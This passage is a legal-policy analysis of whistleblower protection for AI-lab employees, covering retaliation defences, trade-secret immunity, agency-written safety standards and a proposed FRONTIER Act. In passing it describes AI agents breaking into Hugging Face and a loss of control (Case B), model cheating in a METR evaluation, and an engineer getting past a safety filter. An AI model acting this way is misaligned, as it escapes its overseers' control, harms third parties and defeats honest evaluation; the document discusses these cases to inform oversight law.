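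The company's better argument is that, to decide whether a release is dangerous, a court still has to imagine who will use the model and what they will do with it. In *Johnson*, Justice Scalia asked whether the danger of the shotgun was that it might go off by accident or that its owner might later use it in a crime, and "how remote is too remote?" Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result but would have left the clause standing, thought simple possession was too remote from injury because the owner would first have to choose to do something more. The company in Case A could make the same argument about a model that helps with a biological weapon, since nobody is hurt unless a terrorist uses it. SB 53 deals with this by covering models that "materially contribute" to a harm. The federal phrase "substantial and specific danger" does not mention the acts of other people, so judges would have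 to decide whether a danger that depends on those acts counts.

That uncertainty is probably tolerable, because the judge could examine a real model and real test records. The company's argument is stronger when the report is more general. An employee who warns that advanced AI in general may escape human control is asking a court to estimate the risk of an idealised system, much as the judges in *Johnson* had to estimate the risk of an idealised crime. The word "specific" excludes most warnings of that kind. That exclusion frustrates some whistleblowers, but it makes the test easier to defend against a vagueness challenge.

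### Punishing the danger or punishing the retaliation

Fair notice matters more when a law punishes unsafe development itself. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have done so by banning the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. Companies would have had to know before each release how much risk was unreasonable. A company that was unsure might have withheld a useful model or spent months on extra tests.

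A retaliation law does not stop a company from releasing a model. The meaning of "danger" affects only whether the company may punish the person who objected. If the company is unsure, it can keep her in her job, or dismiss her for a reason unrelated to her report and be ready to prove it. A company that steers, in Marshall's phrase, "far wider of the unlawful zone" than it needs to will tolerate more criticism than the law requires, which is close to what the legislature wanted. Vagueness that would be a serious fault in a ban on dangerous releases can therefore be a modest one in a ban on retaliation.

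It may still leave the company paying the researcher who misses deadlines, and her colleagues doing her work. The two kinds of law also overlap in the federal AI bill. To decide whether a report reveals a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, a court has to consider how the company handled that danger. The company would not be liable for the danger itself, but it would have to defend its safety decisions in public to justify a dismissal.

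### Four defences and the effect of a vague definition

The first defence is that the report was not protected. If a statute lists the permitted recipients and newspapers are not among them, it does not cover a report to a newspaper, however grave the danger. It is less clear what a report must contain to be protected, and this uncertainty helps the company in court more than it helps the manager deciding in April whether to dismiss the employee. In court, the company's lawyers can call the memo speculative, as the Merit Systems Protection Board did with some of Teresa Chambers's warnings. But the Board protected other warnings she gave in the same period, so a manager can't safely dismiss someone by relying on this defence. A careful company will treat any serious warning as protected and save the argument for trial. The delay is usually harder on the employee, who may have no salary while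 the lawyers dispute the meaning of "specific".

A company can also argue that the employee's belief was unreasonable. A reassuring study supports this argument only if the employee knew of it or could readily have found it, so developers have a legal reason to share safety results with their staff, although fear of leaks is a reason not to. Sharing them does not help this defence when both sides accept the results but disagree over whether the risk they show is "material".

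The third defence is that the person who made the decision did not know about the report. This works well if a manager in another department cut the researcher's post without having heard of the memo. The defence is less certain if the manager read the memo but took it for routine technical criticism. Managers are likely to make that mistake when the definition is vague, especially where, as in the Parexel case, employees need not explain their reasons to the employer. Under the federal rules, the question is whether the employer knew of or suspected the protected activity. The more sensible reading is that knowing about the memo is enough, because otherwise managers would benefit from not learning the law. An anonymous channel can also help the company, since a manager who does not know or suspect who wrote a report cannot have punished the author for it.

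The same-action defence depends least on the definition. Under SB 53, as published by FindLaw, the company must show that it would have taken the same action "for legitimate, independent reasons" even without the report. The missed deadlines are such a reason. A performance review from January would be good evidence of them, but one written in April, after the memo, would be much weaker. The word "independent" could cause difficulty when the employer objects to how the employee reported. If the researcher sent her memo to 500 colleagues after her manager told her to stop, the two sides would dispute whether the company dismissed her for disobedience or for the memo.

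California's SB 497 also creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer disciplines or dismisses someone within 90 days of whistleblowing, as the law firm Kronick (2023) explains. If the employer then gives a legitimate reason for its action, the employee still has to prove the claim, according to *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024) from the accountants' association CalCPA. The researcher dismissed in April would start with the presumption in her favour, and the company could answer it by citing the missed deadlines. Only protected reports create the presumption, so any dispute about the definition has to be settled first.

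### The trade secret defence

The company's last defence is that the employee revealed its trade secrets. LawAI defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that the company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The design of a model fits this definition easily. An embarrassing test result fits less well, but the report containing it may also describe the model and the test methods.

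The trade-secret exception in California's general whistleblower law (section 1102.5(g) in FindLaw's text) leaves room for this defence. In guidance archived in 2019, *Who is a "Whistleblower"?*, a state regulator interpreted the exception to mean that the law protects no private-sector disclosure that reveals a trade secret. The exception can also be read more narrowly, so that a confidential report to the Attorney General violates nobody's confidentiality, but an employee who relied on that reading would be taking a risk.

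Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 so that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers" by threatening to sue them for theft of trade secrets, in words quoted by the law firm Troutman. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the sections after it, gives whistleblowers immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. To qualify when disclosing a secret outside court, a person must act "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

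| What the employee does with the secret | Does the immunity apply? |
|---|---|
| Sends it in confidence to an attorney general to report a suspected breach of SB 53 | Yes |
| Sends it in confidence to the same office to report a danger that breaks no law | No |
| Shows it to a lawyer to find out whether a suspected violation occurred | Yes |
| Includes it in a court document filed under seal | Yes |
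| Gives it to a journalist | No |
| Obtains it by breaking into files | The immunity does not excuse the break-in |

The engineer in Case A is in the second row if the release broke no law. New York's statute may forbid her employer to fire her for the report, but the federal immunity would not stop the company from suing her over the test results she attached. She could describe the danger without attachments, but her report would then be easier to dismiss as speculation. If she can find a possible violation, she needs only to suspect it to qualify for the immunity. Even then, the company could use the word "solely" to argue that she was really writing about the danger.

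If the company dismisses her and she sues, her position improves a little. The act's rule on retaliation suits lets employees share the secret with their lawyer and use it in court under seal, but only if they were dismissed for reporting a suspected violation of law. She could argue that the dismissal was itself a violation, since New York forbids retaliation for reports of danger, and that the general immunity therefore lets her show the documents to a lawyer. That argument is plausible, but a court might hold that the narrower rule Congress wrote for retaliation suits applies instead.

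Criminal charges are a smaller worry than a lawsuit. Stealing trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison, but the person must intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner. An engineer who only wants an official to read a test result has no such intent.

The limit to violations of law seems to be left over from the section's earlier text. Before 2016 the section already exempted reports of "a suspected violation of law" to a government body with authority over it, and Congress kept the phrase when it widened the exemption. Congress could close the gap by also exempting reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The change would not let an employee pass a secret to a competitor, because the recipients would still be officials and lawyers bound to receive it in confidence.

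### The dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026

Even a perfect definition of danger would leave many disputes unresolved, because the employer and the employee disagree about why the company acted. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT that chief executive Sam Altman announced in October 2025. OpenAI dismissed her the following January. According to TechSpot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and the company said its decision had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, adds that the dismissal followed a leave of absence and that Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues emphasise that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections,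 which included concerns about child safety.

If she brought a claim, a court would have to decide whether her objections fell within the law's definitions. A warning that children would get access to the feature and suffer particular harms might meet the federal danger test, while a general objection to sexual content would look like a policy disagreement. SB 53 would almost certainly not cover either. But even if she had reported something every whistleblower law protects, such as fraud, OpenAI could give the same explanation for dismissing her, and a court would still have to decide whether to believe it.

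A court would want to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, whether the decision-makers knew of the executive's objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives facing similar accusations. Both accounts may be partly true. The colleague may have made a sincere complaint, and the company may have acted on it more readily because the executive had become inconvenient. In California, that would make her objections a contributing factor, and OpenAI would then have to rely on the same-action defence.

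Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that employees will take this as a warning. They are right that outsiders can't tell, because the evidence is in the company's files. But they underestimate the contributing-factor test, which would not require her to show that the discrimination complaint was false. The disputes that took Lawson and Murray to the highest courts were also about causation. A better definition of "unsafe" would not have settled the main dispute in any of these three cases, though three well-known cases don't show how most claims turn out.

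### The costs of protecting too much

Employers fear three main costs from a broad law: strategic complaints, leaked secrets and guarded discussion inside the company.

An employee who expects to be dismissed could write a safety memo to make the dismissal harder. A 90-day presumption strengthens the incentive to do this, and a vague definition makes the memo easier to write, since almost any technical criticism can mention a danger. The existing tests screen out some of these claims. An employee who does not believe the warning fails the subjective test, and a company that recorded the poor performance before the memo can use that record to defend the dismissal. But the company has to pay lawyers to establish either point, and it may prefer to settle.

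LawAI gives the fullest account of the danger to secrets. If a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring an engineer who had access to them. Developers would have less reason to invest in research. A law that protected public disclosure of a dangerous capability might also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. These are good arguments against protecting every disclosure to any recipient, but none of the main American proposals would do that.

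There is little evidence for such costs. LawAI reasons from incentives and does not count cases. Employers' lawyers made a similar prediction after New York's alert, when a Mondaq note told companies to expect internal concerns to reach the Attorney General "whether well-founded or not". The note recommends reviewing development practices, preserving documents and training managers, which gives some idea of what a company would have to spend. New York would be a good place to test the prediction because private employers there have worked under a danger test since January 2022. A researcher could compare the claims filed before and after the change and count how many judges dismissed.

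To address the fear of leaks, LawAI suggests that a law could protect only disclosures to a designated government office or hotline that can store sensitive information securely. An engineer who published instructions for a weapon would then have no protection. Employees would have to trust the office to act, though, and the company would need confidence that its files were safe there. On balance, this is a better way to contain leaks than narrowing the definition of danger, because a narrower definition would also deter careful employees who would report only to the government.

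Limiting who may receive reports does much less to protect discussion inside the company, since most proposals also protect reports to managers. A manager who knows that any memo might support a lawsuit may ask employees to raise concerns by telephone, or ask a lawyer to edit written ones. Colleagues may then lose a clear written record of what the tests found. A legislature could avoid this by protecting only reports to the government, so that managers could argue over a memo without thinking about a trial. But an engineer with doubts about a model would then have good reason to write to the Attorney General before telling anyone who could fix the model.

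## Standards written by a regulator

If an official had already explained what counts as a danger, an engineer could more easily decide whether to send a safety memo to the Attorney General, and a manager could more easily decide whether to dismiss whoever wrote it. A legislature can arrange this by passing a short statute that describes the danger in general terms and leaving an agency to fill in the details. The agency employs specialists, publishes draft regulations, considers comments and then issues final rules, which it can revise as the technology changes. Breaking a regulation is unlawful, so each new one also adds to what employees can report under violation-based laws such as California's section 1102.5.

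Congress has had agencies write safety standards for nuclear power, aviation and rail. People in those industries still disagree about safety, but a worker with a complaint can usually compare the facts with a written standard.

### Nuclear power

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects workers at nuclear plants and at the plants' contractors when they tell their employer about an alleged violation of nuclear safety law, refuse to carry out an unlawful practice after explaining why it is unlawful, or give evidence in official proceedings.

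A separate provision of the act, section 206, requires the directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if they learn of a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard". Congress left the Commission to define that term. Part 21 of the Commission's regulations defines it as a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety.

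"Major reduction" is hardly more exact than "substantial danger", but the regulations lead up to that judgement in steps. Suppose a technician finds that a supplier has delivered a valve for a reactor's cooling system in a different grade of steel from the one the plant ordered. This is a *deviation*, a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents, and the technician can establish it by comparing the valve with the order. The company must then evaluate, normally within 60 days, whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. Nobody has to judge what would happen if the valve failed until this stage. If the deviation could create such a hazard, the valve has a *defect*, and the company must tell the Commission.

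The technician can therefore report the wrong steel without predicting a meltdown. If managers never carry out the evaluation, the technician can report that as a violation.

These steps work because engineers know what a reactor's safety equipment has to do. Part 21 covers equipment that keeps the coolant system intact, shuts the reactor down and keeps it safely shut down, or limits accidents that could expose people outside the plant to radiation. AI has no comparable list. A developer may filter questions about pathogens, train its model to refuse them and watch for suspicious accounts, but no regulator has decided which of these safeguards the public depends on.

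An AI regulator could use this method even if it couldn't calculate the odds of an epidemic. It could require each developer to name the safeguards that justify a release and to evaluate, within a fixed time, any test in which one of them fails. In Case A, an engineer who got past the filter could then report that a named safeguard had failed and that the company had released the model without evaluating the failure. That would be much easier to establish than a specific and substantial danger.

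### Aviation

A 2000 statute known as AIR21 protects airline workers who tell their employer or the federal government about an alleged violation of any Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order, regulation or standard, or of any other federal law on air safety. In December 2020, Congress extended this protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people.

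The statute is short but covers a great deal because the FAA has written so many rules. One kind is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a particular type of aircraft. If a directive requires an inspection every 500 flights and an aircraft has flown 700 times since its last inspection, a mechanic can identify the violation just by counting flights.

The FAA also specifies how unlikely a disaster must be, which SB 53 does not. The agency's rules for large passenger aircraft require any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion per hour of flight. An analyst who calculates that a flight-control fault has a one-in-ten-million chance of occurring per hour can show that it is 100 times too likely. Her manager may challenge her calculation, but they do not have to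 argue about how much risk is acceptable. The researchers Rosa and Martin had no such limit when they disagreed about whether a model's help was "meaningful".

An AI regulator could not simply copy the one-in-a-billion limit from aviation. Aircraft engineers estimate failure rates from component tests and decades of flying. Nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes, and a filter's failure rate depends partly on how hard people try to defeat it. If a regulator adopted the limit now, neither developers nor employees could show whether a model met it.

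### Rail

LawAI describes the Federal Railroad Safety Act as protecting employees who report violations of railroad safety law. The act also protects employees who report a "hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, even if they don't identify a violation. Congress did not define that phrase, so the clause comes close to protecting reports of unsafe practices as such, which the sceptic thinks a law cannot do.

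Employees who refuse to work face a harder test. They must have no reasonable alternative, and a reasonable person in their position would have to see an imminent danger of death or serious injury, with too little time to remove it without refusing. They must also tell the railroad if they can. The stricter test makes sense because a refusal may stop a train, whereas a report causes little disruption. An AI statute could likewise protect employees who give a warning on weaker grounds than it requires of those who refuse to release a model.

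Federal track standards give railroad workers a good idea of what "hazardous" means. They limit the distance between the rails according to train speed. The rails may be at most 4 feet 9¾ inches apart where freight trains may travel at 40 miles per hour, and 4 feet 10 inches where the limit is 10 miles per hour. An inspector who measures 4 feet 10 inches on the faster track has found a violation. If the inspector sees soil slipping away beneath the rails and finds no rule about it, the hazard clause still applies.

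AI lacks both the measurements and the shared experience that make this combination work. Two inspectors with the same gauge should get the same reading, but the results of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how METR scored the cheating. A judge deciding whether slipping soil is hazardous can hear from people who have investigated derailments, but no expert has experience of an AI-assisted epidemic.

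### What the FRONTIER Act would regulate

Congress has before it a bill that would create a regulator for advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of writing the rules. A company's duties would grow with its size:

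| Type of developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
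| Very large frontier developer | Has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its risk controls |

The bill adapts SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and keeps its thresholds for casualties and property damage, but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. A model that helps a criminal build a cyber weapon could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the bill even if a person directs the attack. SB 53's definition excludes that case. However, the bill covers only frontier models, while SB 53's whistleblower rules also cover a frontier developer's smaller models.

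The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules, covering minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to require a new report or justification. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this rulemaking power "narrow". It could still make a considerable difference to employees, because a federal minimum would limit how far a company could weaken its own framework. The Under Secretary would have to review that minimum at least once a year.

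The bill uses thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending to determine which companies it covers. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but may not lower them. If a better training method let a small company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, only Congress could bring that company under the rules.

### Licensed verifiers

An *independent verification organization* is a private body, licensed by the Under Secretary, that judges whether a very large developer's risk controls are adequate. To get a licence, it must submit its benchmarks and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The developer hires it and must give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

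At least every six months, the verifier sends the developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time, a report listing any failures and the corrections it recommends. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. If the verifier finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the danger continues.

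These arrangements would give employees facts they could report without forecasting anything. If a verifier asks for every test of a model's filter and the company leaves out the worst result, the verifier may have no way of knowing that the test took place, but the engineer who ran it would know. Withholding the result would breach the company's duty to give access, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the breach.

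### Acceptable risk as a cost-benefit calculation

The verifier has to decide whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines these as levels of protection high enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

The natural way to apply this is to compare a model's expected benefits (B) with the probability of a catastrophe (p) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The model passes if B > p × L. If the expected benefits are worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability is B divided by L, or 1%.

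| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Do benefits of $10 billion outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $10 billion | No, they are equal |
| 2% | $20 billion | No |

One expert might estimate the risk at 0.5% and another at 2%. The gap between these estimates is small compared with the spread in METR's results. Even if the experts agreed about the model's benefits, the harm a disaster would cause and the meaning of the law, they would still disagree about whether the company meets the legal standard.

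The formula improves on SB 53, which gives no rule for weighing a small chance of a very large disaster. Under the federal definition, once a risk counts as catastrophic, its weight depends on both the probability and the size of the disaster. An employee and a manager who disagree would at least know which quantities to argue about.

But neither of them can look up those quantities. If the company's economists value the benefits at $30 billion, the 2% risk passes. The company knows far more than its critics about those benefits and has a reason to estimate them generously. The bill doesn't specify whether to count the whole value of a model or only what it adds to rival models already on sale. Someone must also assign a dollar value to deaths. American agencies commonly value each death prevented at more than $10 million, so a loss of $1 trillion would be equivalent to fewer than 100,000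 deaths.

A model can also pass under the definition when the company could easily reduce its risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.9%, so the expected loss is $9 billion and the model passes. A $50 million filter would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected loss to $1 billion. The British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" would normally require the filter, but the federal definition would not, because the benefits already exceed the risk. The Under Secretary might still require it through the minimum rules for frameworks.

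Small risks also add up across models. If developers released 20 models, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, every one could pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

Even a company that failed the test would not automatically be breaking the law. The bill lists the violations that carry penalties, such as refusing to hire a verifier or denying it access, but the list does not include inadequate protection against catastrophe. The Under Secretary may issue rules specifying when a company must take corrective action, which could make the standard binding. Without such rules, an engineer who estimates the risk at 2% could conclude that the model is unacceptable under the bill and still have no violation to report.

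The courts might also give the Under Secretary less freedom to interpret "acceptable levels" than the nuclear regulator has with "substantial safety hazard". In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. It accepted that Congress may expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and cited the nuclear provision as an example. The FRONTIER Act defines the standard itself and does not tell the Under Secretary to define it further, so a judge could decide independently what counts as a benefit. Congress could prevent this by instructing the Under Secretary to define the standard further, as it instructed the nuclear regulator to define its term in 1974.

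### The missing whistleblower clause

The bill as introduced does not forbid retaliation, but the June discussion draft it grew from, the Great American AI Act, included whistleblower protections in section 113. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists them among that draft's main provisions on frontier models.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including an employee, can report a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Only large frontier developers can use the separate channel for reports of catastrophic risk, so an engineer who wants to warn about something that has not yet happened would have no official channel under the bill.

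The omission could weaken the verifiers too. They are entitled to interview staff, and some of what they need to know will not be written down. An engineer who tells a verifier that the filter is weaker than the company claims could lose her job for it, and the bill would not protect her.

Other laws would fill part of this gap. Section 1102.5 would protect an engineer in California who reported a violation of the FRONTIER Act to a government agency, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend similar protection nationwide. The two bills would work well together, since the FRONTIER Act would create duties for developers and the other bill would protect people who report a breach. Nuclear law now has both duties and employee protections in a single act, but Congress added the protections in 1978, four years after it passed the act.

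### Which state laws would go

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. This preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law) has no expiry date, while the June draft's would have lasted three years. Trahan's office named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

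The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, which would include most of SB 53, or obligations that a state creates after Congress acts, which would exclude SB 53 entirely. The statement from Trahan's office supports the first reading, but a court would start with the text.

General whistleblower statutes such as section 1102.5 should survive on either reading, because the bill, like the June draft, exempts generally applicable laws. SB 53's own ban on retaliation is a harder case because it targets AI developers, but it probably falls outside the three areas, since punishing an employee is not a matter of transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The ban would still protect less than it does now, when it covers employees who report that their company has broken SB 53. If the company's main duties under SB 53 were unenforceable, employees would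 have few such violations to report.

### The bill in November and December 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the safety provisions with related bills in time for a floor vote in December. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees.

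The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee that holds the bill, as Keith (2026) explains in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

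On 19 November Trahan released a new summary of the bill, in which the preemption clause would become a "floor" and state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), from the same outlet, raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The answer matters for SB 53 because each law is stricter in one respect. The federal bill gives a company 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where SB 53 normally gives 15 days, but only SB 53 forbids retaliation. A court would have to compare the two laws provision by provision, and until it did, an employee might not know which one the company had to follow.

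The dispute over preemption continued at a conference on 1 December, which Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard, arguing that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He criticised the June draft's three-year freeze on state law because three years is "a lifetime in AI".

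Even a revised bill would need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for frontier safety rules, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. In February the White House called Fiefia's own bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It would have required safety plans and incident reports and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill died in the Utah Senate, but Fiefia plans to bring it back.

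### The FRONTIER Act in Cases A to D

In Case A, where the company releases a model that helps with a biological weapon, the engineer would still have no ban on dangerous releases to cite. The company would have to include the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments in a public report, so the engineer could report any statement in it that the company knew was false. The engineer could also show that the release broke the company's framework, which would have to meet the federal minimum. These duties would not apply if the model helped with conventional explosives instead, because the bill's list of weapons does not include explosives.

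The bill would help most in Case B. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model and, unlike SB 53's, does not require anyone to be hurt. If GPT-5.6 Sol or the prototype was a frontier model, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its agents were responsible. If it had not reported the break-in after finding the evidence on 20 July, an employee could have reported the missed deadline on 23 July. The employee who saw the agents' messages in June could say only that OpenAI was losing control, and the bill does not define when control has been lost.

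Case C falls outside the bill, because dependence and delusions are not catastrophic risks. States could still protect children from harmful chatbots.

The outcome for the testers in Case D would depend on the minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary could require developers to finish certain tests before deciding whether to release a frontier model, or to leave a fixed number of days between the last result and the launch. Employees could then compare a rushed schedule with a rule their employer had not written. If the Under Secretary required only "adequate" testing, the testers and their managers could still disagree about whether the schedule allowed enough of it.

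### Should a regulator write the standard?

The main advantage of agency standards over a detailed statute is that an agency can revise them without waiting for Congress when a test no longer measures anything useful. It can also hire people who understand why the test failed. An agency that issues guidance and answers questions would also help employers, who cannot now ask anyone whether a particular safeguard is good enough.

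However, an agency is still slow, though faster than a legislature. The nuclear regulator published its definition of a substantial safety hazard in June 1977, more than two and a half years after Congress passed the act that called for it. If the FRONTIER Act had become law on the day it was introduced, the first rules would have been due in January 2027. Even if the Under Secretary had met every deadline and licensed a verifier immediately, a company might not have had to hire one until January 2028. Developers would have released several generations of models by then, and an employee who needed the rules before they were issued would have had nothing to cite.

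Industry influence is harder to measure. A regulator needs staff who understand frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies it would regulate or may hope to. Very few companies are large enough to need a verifier under the bill, so a verifier that lost one client could lose much of its income. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, and the Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's licence if approved models turn out to be inadequately protected. But the bill also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

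Even an experienced regulator can fail in this way, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. It let Boeing employees carry out much of the plane's certification work on its behalf. In 2020, after two crashes, a House committee concluded that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest that endangered passengers. The detailed rules that help aviation whistleblowers were in force throughout, but they help less when the people checking compliance depend on the manufacturer.

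A new administration could also weaken the rules. By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party. Even this structure gives limited protection, since President Trump removed a commissioner in June 2025. The FRONTIER Act would give most of the rulemaking power to one official, an Under Secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. The Under Secretary could not abolish a rule quickly, because changing it requires notice and public comment, and courts can reject a change that lacks good reasons. But an Under Secretary who disliked the rules could let them go out of date or rarely enforce them.

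These weaknesses would harm employees most if they could report only violations of the regulator's rules. The railroad statute avoids this by protecting reports of hazards as well as violations, so an inspector does not lose protection because an agency is slow, reluctant to regulate or under new leadership. An AI statute could do the same by protecting reports of violations where the regulator has set standards, and reports of a substantial and specific danger where it has not. Employers would have less certainty than under a list of rules alone, but the list would grow as the regulator learned more, and fewer disputes would then depend on the meaning of "substantial and specific danger".

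## Industry codes, professional ethics and outside auditors

Until a regulator writes such standards, an engineer may have to rely on other texts, such as a professional society's code of ethics, a technical standard, or a code of practice that the company has signed. These texts often describe good practice in more detail than a statute does. But most of them do not have the force of law, so an employee who reports a breach may not have reported anything that counts as wrongdoing under the law.

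Employees usually bring such a text into court through the doctrine that forbids dismissals in violation of public policy. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, published in 2024 the same week as the "Right to Warn" letter, the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn said that about 45 states recognise some version of this doctrine. He thought it should cover an AI developer who has a valid concern about a catastrophe. Two New Jersey decisions suggest he was too optimistic, because in both an employee with a sincere concern about health lost.

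### Grace Pierce and the saccharin

In 1975 Dr. Grace Pierce ran one of the three main medical research sections at Ortho Pharmaceutical. She was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, then suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But the team then decided to go ahead with the existing formula, apparently because the marketing division wanted it to. Only Pierce objected, saying that the work would violate her Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project. She believed he was demoting her, so she resigned and sued.

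In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that an employer may not dismiss someone in violation of a "clear mandate of public policy". The court said to look for that policy in statutes, regulations and judicial decisions, but accepted that a professional code of ethics may sometimes express it too. A code that serves only the interests of the profession would not count.

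Pierce lost under this new rule. She had testified that she did not know whether the saccharin was unsafe, only that it was controversial, and she accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. Pollock saw a difference of medical opinion and wrote that "chaos would result" if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether research continued. He also found the oath's promise never to do harm too general to forbid research that did not yet involve patients.

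The Food and Drug Administration's role was important to Pollock's reasoning. Ortho could not test the drug on people without the agency's permission, so Pierce could not have hurt anyone by continuing her work. Pollock wrote that the case would be "far different" if the agency had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on human tests anyway. In the United States, developers can release an AI model without any agency's approval. If an engineer objects just before a launch, the model may reach the public the next day, so a court would have less reason to assume that someone else will catch the problem.

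Justice Pashman dissented and listed several medical codes much more specific than the oath, including the Declaration of Helsinki. Under its 1975 version, doctors were to stop a study if its hazards outweighed its potential benefits. The majority answered that Pierce had not relied on any of these codes.

### James Hitesman and the nursing home

James Hitesman was a nurse and shift supervisor at a New Jersey nursing home with about 145 patients. In January 2008 he noticed that five colleagues were off sick with respiratory and stomach symptoms and many patients had similar symptoms. He complained to managers, then called local, county and state health officials under a false name. Dissatisfied with their response, he gave a television station some of the home's records with the patients' details only partly removed, and the home fired him.

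New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act protects health professionals who report "improper quality of patient care", which it defines to include a breach of "any professional code of ethics". Hitesman therefore seemed to start from a stronger position than Pierce. He relied on the American nurses' code of ethics, the nursing home's staff handbook and its statement of residents' rights. A jury found the home liable but awarded him nothing.

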